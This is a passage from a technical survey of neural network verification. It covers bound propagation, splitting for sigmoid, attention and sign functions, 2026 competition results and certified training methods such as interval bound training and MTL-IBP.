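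is a valid cut. When the first neuron is off, the left side is at most 0. When it is on, y₁ is x and y₂ is at least x − 1/2, so the difference is at most 1/2. Since a₁ never exceeds 1, the cut proves f(x) ≤ 1/2 without any split. It also excludes the false solution behind the bound of 0.75, where y₁ and a₁ are both 0.75 and y₂ is 0.

Finding the cut in a network this small is as hard as solving the problem, but in a large network, a cut that involves only a few neurons can help across many subproblems. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on these methods, uses two cutting-plane techniques, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS derives cuts from the search itself. For example, the verifier may have proved the property for a subproblem where neurons 1, 2 and 3 are all active. If that proof didn't rely on neuron 3 being active, no counterexample can have neurons 1 and 2 both active, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 is a valid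 cut elsewhere in the search. Conflict analysis in Reluplex uses the same idea to skip branches.

Clip-and-Verify, a more recent addition, uses bounds that prove only part of what is needed. In the running example, setting α = 0 gives the bound f(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2, which proves the property for every x up to 0.2 but not on the whole interval. The verifier can discard the inputs up to 0.2, and the first neuron is always active on the rest. According to the team's description in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, the technique more than halved both problem size and running time on one type of stability proof for controllers.

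### Why graphics processors help

A graphics processor performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. This suits bound propagation, which, like running the network itself, consists mostly of matrix multiplications. All subproblems pass through the same layers, so the verifier can bound many of them in one batch. Shi and colleagues adjust the batch size to fill the processor's memory.

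Simplex is much harder to run this way because each pivot depends on the result of the previous one, and two subproblems that start out almost identical may soon need different pivots. Wang and colleagues found that their method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs on a common set of image questions. The speedup came from both the algorithm and the hardware, since the linear programs could not use the graphics processor.

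Ten of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition ran on a machine with a graphics processor. The other three finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth, but two of them, SuperSimple and SobolBox, use such simple methods that hardware is probably not the main reason for their low rankings.

### The 2026 ranking

α,β-CROWN has won the competition every year since 2021. In the regular track of 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues give the following results, where the highest possible score is 2,400:

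| Place | Tool | Score | Holds | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,056 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,001 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 985 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 |
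| 10 | ACT | 650 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 451 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the year before, the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which placed second, also tunes the slopes of its ReLU relaxations and splits cases on a graphics processor.

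Penalties for wrong answers affected some of the other rankings. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on a benchmark of sentence classifiers and scored zero there. Without them, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT. Agate scored zero largely because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

### Residual networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

Two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, test residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that add one layer's output to a later layer's. The shortcuts are linear, so they need no relaxation. CIFAR-100 has 32-by-32-pixel images in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger images in 200 classes.

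| | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 3.6 million |
| Convolutional layers | 17 and 19 | 17 |
| Linear layers | 2 each | 2 |
| Instances | 200 | 200 |
| Time limit | 100 s | 100 s |

These networks have about 200 to 300 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. In return, the properties are only local robustness around individual pictures. The main results were:

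| Tool | CIFAR-100: holds | Violated | Settled | TinyImageNet: holds | Violated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 79.0% | 139 | 39 | 89.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 68.5% | 100 | 36 | 68.0% |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 61.0% | 104 | 36 | 70.0% |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 59.5% | 75 | 35 | 55.0% |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 52.5% | 80 | 10 | 45.0% |
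| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 16.5% | 0 | 35 | 17.5% |

The top two tools are practically tied. Most tools found nearly the same number of violations, so the differences are almost entirely in the proofs. SuperSimple, which tunes α but never splits, proved nothing on either benchmark. It ran without a graphics processor and may have been too slow, but the result is also consistent with how the benchmarks were built.

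The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both, had removed the pictures that plain CROWN could already verify. A random sample of pictures would therefore give higher percentages, so these are not the networks' certified accuracy. For example, if plain CROWN had verified half of the original CIFAR-100 pictures, α,β-CROWN's 80% on the remainder would correspond to 90% overall. The CIFAR-100 networks are not typical, however, because their developers used CROWN bounds during training, which tends to make a network easier to verify.

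Image-classification benchmarks also account for 200 of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle correctly, including 40 on CIFAR-100, 23 on TinyImageNet and 77 on small vision transformers.

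## Sigmoid, attention and sign functions in practice

Splitting a ReLU removes its approximation error, but this is true of few other functions. Verifiers still bound the others with straight lines and split where the bounds are loose, though how much a split helps depends on the function.

### Chords and tangents

To bound a curved function over a range of inputs, a verifier needs one straight line above the curve and one below it. For positive inputs, the sigmoid is concave, so a chord (the line joining two points on the curve) lies below it and every tangent lies above it.

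On the range from 0 to 2, the chord is up to 0.041 below the sigmoid. If the verifier splits the range at 1, the two new chords are at most 0.007 and 0.012 below it. Halving a narrow range cuts the gap to about a quarter, so repeated splitting shrinks the gap quickly but never to zero.

To see what this does to a proof, take

d(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x), for x between 0 and 2.

The true maximum is about 0.1501, near x = 1.06. An upper bound on d needs a tangent for the first neuron and a chord for the second. The best tangent gives σ(2x) ≤ 0.691 + 0.190x, and the chord gives σ(x) ≥ 0.5 + 0.190x. The x terms cancel, leaving d(x) ≤ 0.191. The excess over the true maximum is the chord's gap of 0.041. Repeated halving improves the bound on the piece that contains the maximum:

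| Piece | Upper bound on d |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.1910 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.1558 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.1520 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.1507 |

If the property is that d never exceeds 0.16, one split is enough, because the bound on the other half, from 0 to 1, is 0.1504. If the limit is exactly the true maximum, splitting has the same problem as NeVer's boxes, because the chord at the maximum is always slightly too low unless a split falls exactly on that point.

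If the range includes both negative and positive inputs, the sigmoid's chord may cross the curve, because the sigmoid is convex for negative inputs. The verifier can then use a tangent that stays on one side of the curve over the whole range. On the range from −1 to 1, the tangent at 0.5 works, though it is only 0.001 above the curve at the left end.

This is enough for the network from the NeVer section, s(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1/2). The tangent at 0.5 bounds the first neuron from above, and the tangent at −0.5 bounds the second from below. Both have the same slope, so x cancels again, and s is at most 0.1274. The true maximum is 0.1244. The two tangents need no splitting, whereas NeVer's boxes gave a bound of 0.187 even after a refinement.

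The verifier can tune the tangent point just as it tunes α for a ReLU. All of this also applies to tanh, which is a stretched and shifted sigmoid (tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1).

### Which neuron to split, and where

For a ReLU network, the verifier only has to choose which neuron to split, since the split point is always zero. A curved function can be split anywhere. GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN, chooses both the neuron and the split point.

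To choose the neuron, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound. Computing the real bound for every candidate would take too long, so it uses a shortcut:

1. Splitting a neuron changes the lines only for the functions that use its value. GenBaB updates those lines and works backwards from there to the neuron. This gives a bound on the output of the form a·z + c, where z is the neuron's value.
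2. During the initial verification, GenBaB stored linear bounds on z in terms of the network's input. It now substitutes these for z, which skips all the layers in between.
3. The result is a linear function of the input, which is easy to evaluate over the whole region.

An older rule, designed for ReLU networks, stops earlier and ignores the remaining linear term.

GenBaB chooses the split points before verification starts. For a given input range, the best point leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. GenBaB finds this point for all ranges between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, and stores the results in a table. During verification, it looks up the closest range. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and each table works for every picture.

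This makes little difference for the sigmoid. On the range from 0 to 2, with each tangent at the middle of its piece, the best split point is about 1.07 instead of 1, which reduces the area by less than 2%.

Shi and colleagues also derived adjustable lines for two more functions:

- Sine: where the chord crosses the curve, GenBaB uses a tangent instead. If the range covers several waves, the upper line touches a crest and can tilt only slightly. Over many waves, the two lines are almost flat at 1 and −1, so they say very little about the output until the verifier splits the range.
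- GELU: this smooth relative of ReLU, common in transformers, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. If the range includes zero, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is an adjustable tangent. Otherwise, GenBaB treats it much like a sigmoid.

### What splitting achieved in 2024

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small colour pictures in which each colour value could change by 1/255. They removed the pictures that plain CROWN could already verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, and kept up to 100 for each network. GenBaB had 300 seconds per picture. These are the numbers proved for networks with four layers of 100 neurons:

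| Activation function | No splitting | Older rule, split in the middle | New rule, split in the middle | New rule, precomputed split points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Choosing the right neuron to split mattered most for sigmoid, tanh and sine, while the precomputed split points helped mainly with GELU and sine. Results improved most on the sine network, as one would expect, because straight lines bound sine only loosely over a wide range.

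These networks are tiny, and the results got worse with size. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB verified 24 pictures for sigmoid, 22 for sine and 39 for GELU. On some older sigmoid networks for handwritten digits, it barely improved on the version without splitting. On a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, both versions verified 62 of 100 pictures. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because nobody had trained these networks for robustness.

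### The power-flow benchmark

The ml4acopf benchmark comes from electrical engineering. Grid operators must set their generators so that supply matches demand and no line or voltage exceeds its limits. A neural network can predict good settings much faster than an optimiser can compute them, but its predictions may violate these constraints. The verifier must prove that, for all demands near a given pattern, the worst violation stays within a tolerance.

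Despite the curved functions in these networks, α,β-CROWN's success rate of 98.6% in 2026 was better than on most of the ReLU image classifiers.

The structure of these networks helps explain the result. According to Ladner and colleagues, the part that predicts the settings uses only ReLUs. The curved functions are in a second part, which calculates how far a prediction breaks the constraints. The benchmark's proposers had to put this calculation inside the network because the older query format had no trigonometric functions. Because the curved functions come at the end, their approximation errors pass through few later layers. In a deep sigmoid network, by contrast, each layer's bounds depend on the previous layer's loose bounds.

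The choice of properties also helps. The proposers adjusted the allowed changes in demand and the tolerances until a simple gradient attack no longer found violations easily. This favours properties that hold, though it doesn't guarantee that they hold by a comfortable margin.

Splitting on the curved functions made only a small difference here. The 2024 tests covered 23 of these questions, one of which had a counterexample. Of the other 22, α,β-CROWN proved 16 without splitting, 21 when it split only ReLUs, and all 22 when it could split any function.

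### Why attention is harder

A transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens, such as words or patches of a picture. Its attention layers let each token take in information from the others:

1. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. Each is a set of weighted sums.
2. To decide how much token i should take from token j, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, number by number, and adds up the products. This is the score s_j.
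3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j is e^(s_j) divided by the sum of e^(s_k) over all tokens k.
4. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which is a linear operation, but in steps 2 and 4 both factors depend on the input.

A product xy has two natural upper bounds, both of them planes. If x lies between x₁ and x₂, and y between y₁ and y₂, then

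xy ≤ y₂x + x₁y − x₁y₂ and xy ≤ y₁x + x₂y − x₂y₁.

The first upper plane follows from (x − x₁)(y₂ − y) ≥ 0, and the second is derived in the same way. There are also two lower planes. If both factors lie between −1 and 1, the upper planes are 1 + x − y and 1 − x + y. At x = 0.5 and y = −0.5, the true product is −0.25. The second plane gives 0 there, but the first gives 2, which is above the product's maximum of 1. At x = −0.5 and y = 0.5, the first plane gives 0 and the second gives 2.

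Shi and colleagues use a weighted average of the two planes, which is also a valid bound, and let the verifier tune the weight. Splitting helps less than it does with a sigmoid. At the midpoint of both ranges, each plane is above the product by a quarter of the width of x's range times the width of y's range. Halving the range of one factor only halves this gap, while halving a sigmoid's range cuts its gap to about a quarter. To get the same reduction, a verifier has to split both factors, which creates four subproblems.

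Softmax adds a different difficulty because each numerator also appears in the denominator. With only two tokens, softmax reduces to a sigmoid, since e^a/(e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b). If both scores lie between −1 and 1, the weight is between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that bounds each operation separately with intervals treats e^a in the numerator and e^a in the denominator as unrelated. It puts the numerator between 0.37 and 2.72 and the denominator between 0.74 and 5.44, which allows a weight as high as 3.7, although no softmax weight can exceed 1. Linear bounds preserve some of the connection between numerator and denominator, but not all of it.

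(A softmax at the very end of a classifier is harmless, because it does not change which class has the highest score. The verifier can leave it out.)

### The vision transformer benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a competition benchmark with two small vision transformers that classify colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
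| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 59.8% | 62.2% |

An attention head is one copy of the calculation above, and several run in parallel. With these patch sizes, the first network splits each picture into only four patches and the second into sixteen.

The team also replaced layer normalisation, which most transformers use, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each token by the spread of its own numbers, so it involves squares, a square root and a division that all depend on the input. After training, batch normalisation rescales by fixed constants, a linear operation that needs no relaxation.

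Each colour value may change by up to 1/255, and a verifier has 100 seconds per picture. The 200 pictures exclude those that a simple bound calculation could verify and those for which a strong attack found a counterexample. In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided 123 of the 200.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned answers for all 200 instances, but no independent check has confirmed them. Ladner and colleagues report the proposers' warning that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, since it has almost no known counterexamples left to reveal a false "holds". ACT's result is also surprising because it settled only 49 of the 200 instances on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN. Until someone checks ACT's answers, 123 is the safer figure for how many instances tools can decide here.

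The tests that Shi and colleagues ran in 2024 on similar transformers suggest where the progress came from. They report these numbers of proved pictures:

| Network | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting any function | Pictures tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

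Each transformer layer also contains an ordinary ReLU network, which processes the tokens after the attention step. Nearly all the improvement came from splitting those ReLUs. Splitting products and exponentials as well added only one or two pictures per network. This could mean that the attention bounds were already good enough on these pictures, or that splitting is a poor way to improve those bounds. The slow improvement from splitting products makes the second explanation plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

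### Tuning the planes in deeper transformers

Better planes could help without any splitting. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the observation that the lower of the two upper planes is always the better bound. If U₁ and U₂ are the planes, this lower value is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

This expression isn't linear, so a verifier cannot pass it through the network directly, but its only nonlinear part is now a ReLU, which verifiers can already relax. Replacing ReLU(z) with its lower line αz gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, with α between 0 and 1. The method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The rule-based version sets each α to 0 if the range of the ReLU's input extends further below zero than above it, and to 1 if it extends further above. The optimising version tunes every α by following the gradient of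 the final bound.

As printed, the rule cannot choose between the two planes. By the paper's formulas, the input of this ReLU always ranges from −w to w, where w is the width of one factor's range multiplied by the width of the other's, so the two sides are always equal. This agrees with Shi and colleagues, who note that both planes are optimal when judged by the gap they leave around the product. Any benefit from the rule must come from how the program breaks ties, or from a tighter calculation of the range than the paper describes. The optimising version avoids the problem because it evaluates the planes by their effect on the network's output.

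Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. In each of 1,400 tasks, they searched for the largest change to one word's numerical representation that the method could prove harmless. They compared the results with those of a 2020 method that always uses the same plane.

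With one layer, all three methods performed similarly. With six layers, in the best cases, the rule-based version proved robustness to changes 1.8 times as large as the older method did, and the optimising version to changes 3.6 times as large. It makes sense that the gap grows with depth, since a loose bound in an early layer loosens every bound after it.

The optimising version's better bounds take much longer to compute. For the six-layer networks on one of the two datasets, the older method took 11 seconds on average, the rule-based version 13 seconds and the optimising version 16 minutes. Across all the networks, the optimising version took 34 to 97 times as long as the older method.

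It is less clear how much BuFFeT adds to current tools. GenBaB already used the same weighted average of the same planes, with tunable weights, in 2024, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the two. Their experiments do show that tuning the planes helps in transformers with up to six layers, deeper than those in the competition. But these transformers use a simplified normalisation that leaves out the variance, so, like the competition's, they avoid one of the parts of a standard model that are hard to verify.

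### Sign neurons

Binarised networks use the sign function as their activation function, and their weights and the values passed between neurons are 1 or −1. They need little memory and energy, which makes them attractive for small devices in vehicles.

In theory, they should suit an exact verifier. Inside the network, a sign neuron only checks whether enough of its inputs agree with its weights. Take a neuron with inputs a, b and c, weights 1, 1 and −1, and no bias. It outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements "a is 1", "b is 1" and "c is −1" are true. Writing a, b and c for "the input is 1", this is the logical formula

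(a or b) and (a or not c) and (b or not c).

A SAT solver, which handles only true/false variables, can work with such formulas without approximation. Batch normalisation before a sign neuron just moves the threshold at which the neuron switches. Only the first layer needs real arithmetic, because it receives pixel values.

The sign function is much less convenient for a verifier based on linear bounds. The following table compares the largest gap between each function and its upper bound over an input range of width w. The range is centred on zero for ReLU and sign. For the product, each factor has a range of width w, and the upper bound is the lower of the two planes.

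| Function | Largest gap | After one split in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | w/4 | zero |
| Product | w²/4 | half as large |
| Sign | 2 | zero |

For comparison, the gap between a sigmoid and its chord, on one side of zero, is at most about 0.012w².

Shrinking the input region makes w smaller and tightens the bounds for the other functions, but the gap for a sign neuron stays at 2 as long as the neuron can still switch. Flips in one layer can also cause flips in the next. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 values of 1 or −1, and the total is 10. Each value that flips from 1 to −1 lowers the total by 2, so six such flips are enough to change the neuron's output. A verifier that cannot rule out those six flips has to allow for both outputs.

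The same arithmetic applies to the network itself. If six inputs actually flip, the neuron's output changes, so loose bounds and a fragile network can have the same cause.

### The traffic-sign networks

The competition's traffic-sign benchmark comes from Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara. It has three binarised networks, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, that distinguish 43 kinds of German road sign. Two classify more than 95% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and the third about 82%.

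In 2026, the tools found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances and proved none of the properties. The sign function, the tools and the networks are all possible explanations.

The 36 violations are flaws in the networks. Each counterexample is a real input that the network misclassifies, so no verifier could have proved those properties. The benchmark's description doesn't mention training against attacks, and Shi and colleagues point out that networks without it are usually so vulnerable that verification is possible only for much smaller changes to the input.

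The 36 violations are also not independent. The benchmark uses only nine pictures, three for each network, and tests each with changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255. A counterexample found with a limit of 3 also counts for limits of 5, 10 and 15. If every picture had a counterexample at 3 but none that the tools could find at 1, there would be exactly 36 violations and nine open instances, but the totals alone don't establish that this happened.

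The tools' limitations are a plausible explanation for the nine open instances. α,β-CROWN's and PyRAT's developers list many supported functions, including sigmoid but not sign. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU-based networks. NeuralSAT borrows its search method from SAT solvers but still relies on numerical bounds for the network. No entrant describes translating sign neurons directly into logic. With 480 seconds per instance and up to 12,288 input values, such a translation might also fail, but the competition has not tested it.

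The sign function alone cannot explain the results, since verifiers can split it into exact cases just as they do ReLU. Nine images and three networks, apparently trained without robustness in mind, are too little evidence to conclude that sign networks are harder to verify in practice. A fairer test would use binarised networks trained to resist small input changes and include at least one verifier designed for such networks.

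## Training networks so that they can be verified

Two of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues tested had the same architecture and differed only in how they were trained. One had far more unstable neurons as a result, and it took almost forty times as long to verify.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. With two classes, a common loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class over the wrong one. This loss depends only on the examples themselves, so nothing in ordinary training favours weights that make the network easier to verify. Certified training changes the loss to favour networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

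### A penalty on unstable neurons

The most direct approach is to penalise instability. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a term to the loss for every ReLU neuron. If the neuron's input lies between l and u, the term is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. The middle two rows below are the neurons of the running example:

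| l | u | l·u | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.94 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.24 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −2 | 2 | −4 | 1.00 |

A count of unstable neurons would not work as a penalty, because it changes in jumps and training needs a slope. The tanh curve has a slope everywhere, but it is almost flat for very wide ranges like the one in the last row, so the penalty has little effect on those neurons.

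Computing l and u exactly is impractical during training. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that even deciding whether a single neuron is stable is NP-hard. Xiao and colleagues instead used interval arithmetic, which gives ranges wider than the exact ones. The penalty therefore applies to every unstable neuron, but also to some stable ones.

They combined the penalty with several simpler measures. These are their results for handwritten digits, where each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could change by up to 0.1:

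| Training, each row adding one step | Accuracy | Proved robust | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| Pushing weights towards zero | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Deleting very small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| Removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Penalty on unstable neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 pictures, with an hour for each, while the others cover all 10,000 test pictures, with two minutes for each. Even so, most of the speedup clearly came from the steps before the penalty was added. Zero weights make the verifier's linear programs smaller, and small weights narrow the neurons' ranges, so these steps probably also made some neurons stable.

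In a separate comparison, Xiao and colleagues changed only the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

The penalty reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, when each colour value could change by up to 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 51% to 40%, while the share of pictures proved robust rose from 7% to 20%. The share that withstood a strong attack fell from 31% to 27%. The share that is truly robust lies between the proved share and the share that withstands attacks, and the penalty mainly narrowed the gap between those two. The penalised network may therefore be less robust than the original, even though the verifier could prove more about it.

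*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) refines this kind of penalty. For each unstable neuron, it adds 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), where s = u/(u − l) is the slope of the triangle's upper line. This favours neurons whose upper line is nearly flat. The method also replaces some ReLUs with straight lines, which need no split. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than an earlier replacement method that used the 2018 penalty.

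Both approaches change the network, so the resulting proofs do not apply to the original network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) raises this point and leaves the network unchanged. Its method looks for neurons that become stable within a subproblem after the verifier has split on others.

### Making stable neurons unstable

ReluSplitter, the tool behind the competition benchmark of that name, does the opposite of the penalty and makes stable neurons unstable. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, illustrate it with a neuron whose input z always lies between 3 and 7. ReluSplitter replaces this stable neuron with three:

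a = ReLU(z − 4.5), b = ReLU(4.5 − z), output = ReLU(a − b + 4.5).

The output is still z, but z − 4.5 ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, so a and b are both unstable. This raises the number of unstable neurons in the example network from two to four, and the number of on/off combinations from 4 to 16. The triangle relaxation, which was exact for the original neuron, now allows an output up to 0.94 too high.

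The effect on verifiers is large. Li and Nguyen report that verification took more than five times as long on average for a set of digit classifiers. On two sets of convolutional and residual networks, some questions that had taken less than two minutes to answer were still unanswered after twenty.

The 2026 benchmark applies the tool to questions from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and gives verifiers three times as long on the rewritten versions. Ladner and colleagues report that seven verifiers each found all 24 violations but completed anywhere from 9 to 96 proofs. This fits how verifiers work, since searching for counterexamples mostly involves running the network, whose outputs have not changed, while a proof depends on how the network computes those outputs.

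ReluSplitter also makes networks larger. Each replaced neuron becomes three, and the network gains a layer, with extra neurons to carry the other values through it. The slowdown alone therefore doesn't prove that stability matters more than size. A good control would use the same construction with 2 in place of 4.5. This would add as many neurons, but all of them would be stable because z − 2 is always positive.

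The 2018 experiments partly fill this gap, because verification became 65 times faster while the network stayed the same size. Together with the results of Tjeng and colleagues, they are strong evidence that the number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

### Training on interval bounds

Stability isn't the whole explanation either. The running example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2) computes the same function as

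1/2 − ReLU(1/2 − ReLU(x)).

Both versions have two ReLUs, and all of them are unstable for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 for the first version, too loose to prove the limit of 0.6. For the second, it works as follows:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. The input of the outer ReLU lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so its output lies between 0 and 1/2.
3. The network's output therefore lies between 0 and 1/2.

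This is exact, and it proves the property without a split. The intervals are loose in the first version because it subtracts one neuron's output from another's, which the second version never does. If training can steer a network towards weights like those in the second version, even the simplest bounds may be enough for a proof.

Interval-bound training makes networks easier to verify by putting the bounds into the loss. For each training picture, it propagates the whole neighbourhood through the network to compute a lower bound on the margin, then uses that bound in place of the margin in the loss. The resulting loss is never below the true worst loss in the neighbourhood, so reducing it limits the loss that any allowed change can cause. If the lower bound is positive, the network is already proved robust for that picture.

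Calculating the intervals takes little enough computation to repeat at every training step. Early in training, however, a deep network's intervals are so wide that they give almost no information. Training therefore usually starts with tiny input neighbourhoods and enlarges them gradually.

The competition's CORA benchmark compares three training methods, using one architecture with seven layers of 250 ReLUs and three image datasets. For each dataset, the proposers trained one network normally, one on interval bounds and one on a more detailed description of the possible outputs. The best tools proved 25 of the 180 properties and found 127 violations. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 21, so splitting added few proofs within the short time limits. The totals don't show which training method produced the provable networks.

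### Why looser bounds can train better

Training on intervals has often produced higher certified accuracy than training on tighter relaxations, even though tighter bounds bring the training loss closer to the true worst case. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) found that tightness matters, but that the loss should also change continuously with the weights and not be too sensitive to them.

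A single neuron shows how a tighter method can fail the first requirement. Take ReLU(x + b), with x between −1 and 1, where b is a bias that training can adjust. The basic version of CROWN bounds the neuron from below by a line of slope 0 if its range lies mostly below zero, and of slope 1 if it lies mostly above:

| b | Lower line | CROWN's lower bound | Interval lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
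| 0.01 | x + 0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |

A tiny change in b moves CROWN's bound by almost 1, and a gradient gives no warning of such a jump. The interval bound doesn't move. (On this neuron it is also the better bound, but CROWN usually does better across several layers.)

Sensitivity is a separate problem. The triangle's upper line depends on the ratio u/(u − l), and the next layer's bounds depend on that line, so a small change to an early weight can affect the final bound in complicated ways. Interval bounds depend on the weights more simply, which makes them easier to optimize during training.

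Training with looser bounds also affects the resulting network. Training on intervals penalises the kind of cancellation in the running example, so the intervals become tighter as training proceeds. A bound that is very loose on an ordinary network can be quite accurate on a network trained with it.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested whether the shape of the loss was the obstacle in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They smoothed out jumps in the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. Tighter relaxations then often produced better networks, which supports the explanation. However, the smoothing takes a lot of computation, so intervals still have a practical advantage.

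### Mixing an attack with a bound

Interval bounds overestimate the worst loss, and training on them alone can cost a great deal of accuracy. Training on attacks errs the other way. It follows the gradient to find a damaging change to each picture and uses the loss there, but a worse change may exist. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), takes a weighted average of the two:

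loss = (1 − w) · (loss under attack) + w · (loss from interval bounds).

Suppose the attack reduces the margin on some picture to 1, while the interval bound guarantees only that the margin is at least −2:

| w | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 2.13 |

The true worst loss lies between the first and last rows, so some value of w would match it exactly. That value differs from picture to picture and nobody knows it in advance, so developers choose w by experiment. A larger w tightens the interval bounds, which leaves a verifier less work to do after training, but it usually lowers accuracy.

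Even a small weight on the interval loss may be useful. The α,β-CROWN team trained one of the competition's two vision transformers mainly on attacks and gave the interval loss a weight of only 0.01.

### What certified training costs in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used MTL-IBP to train the six networks in the competition benchmark Challenging Certified Training. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons per layer. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

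| Pictures and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
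| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

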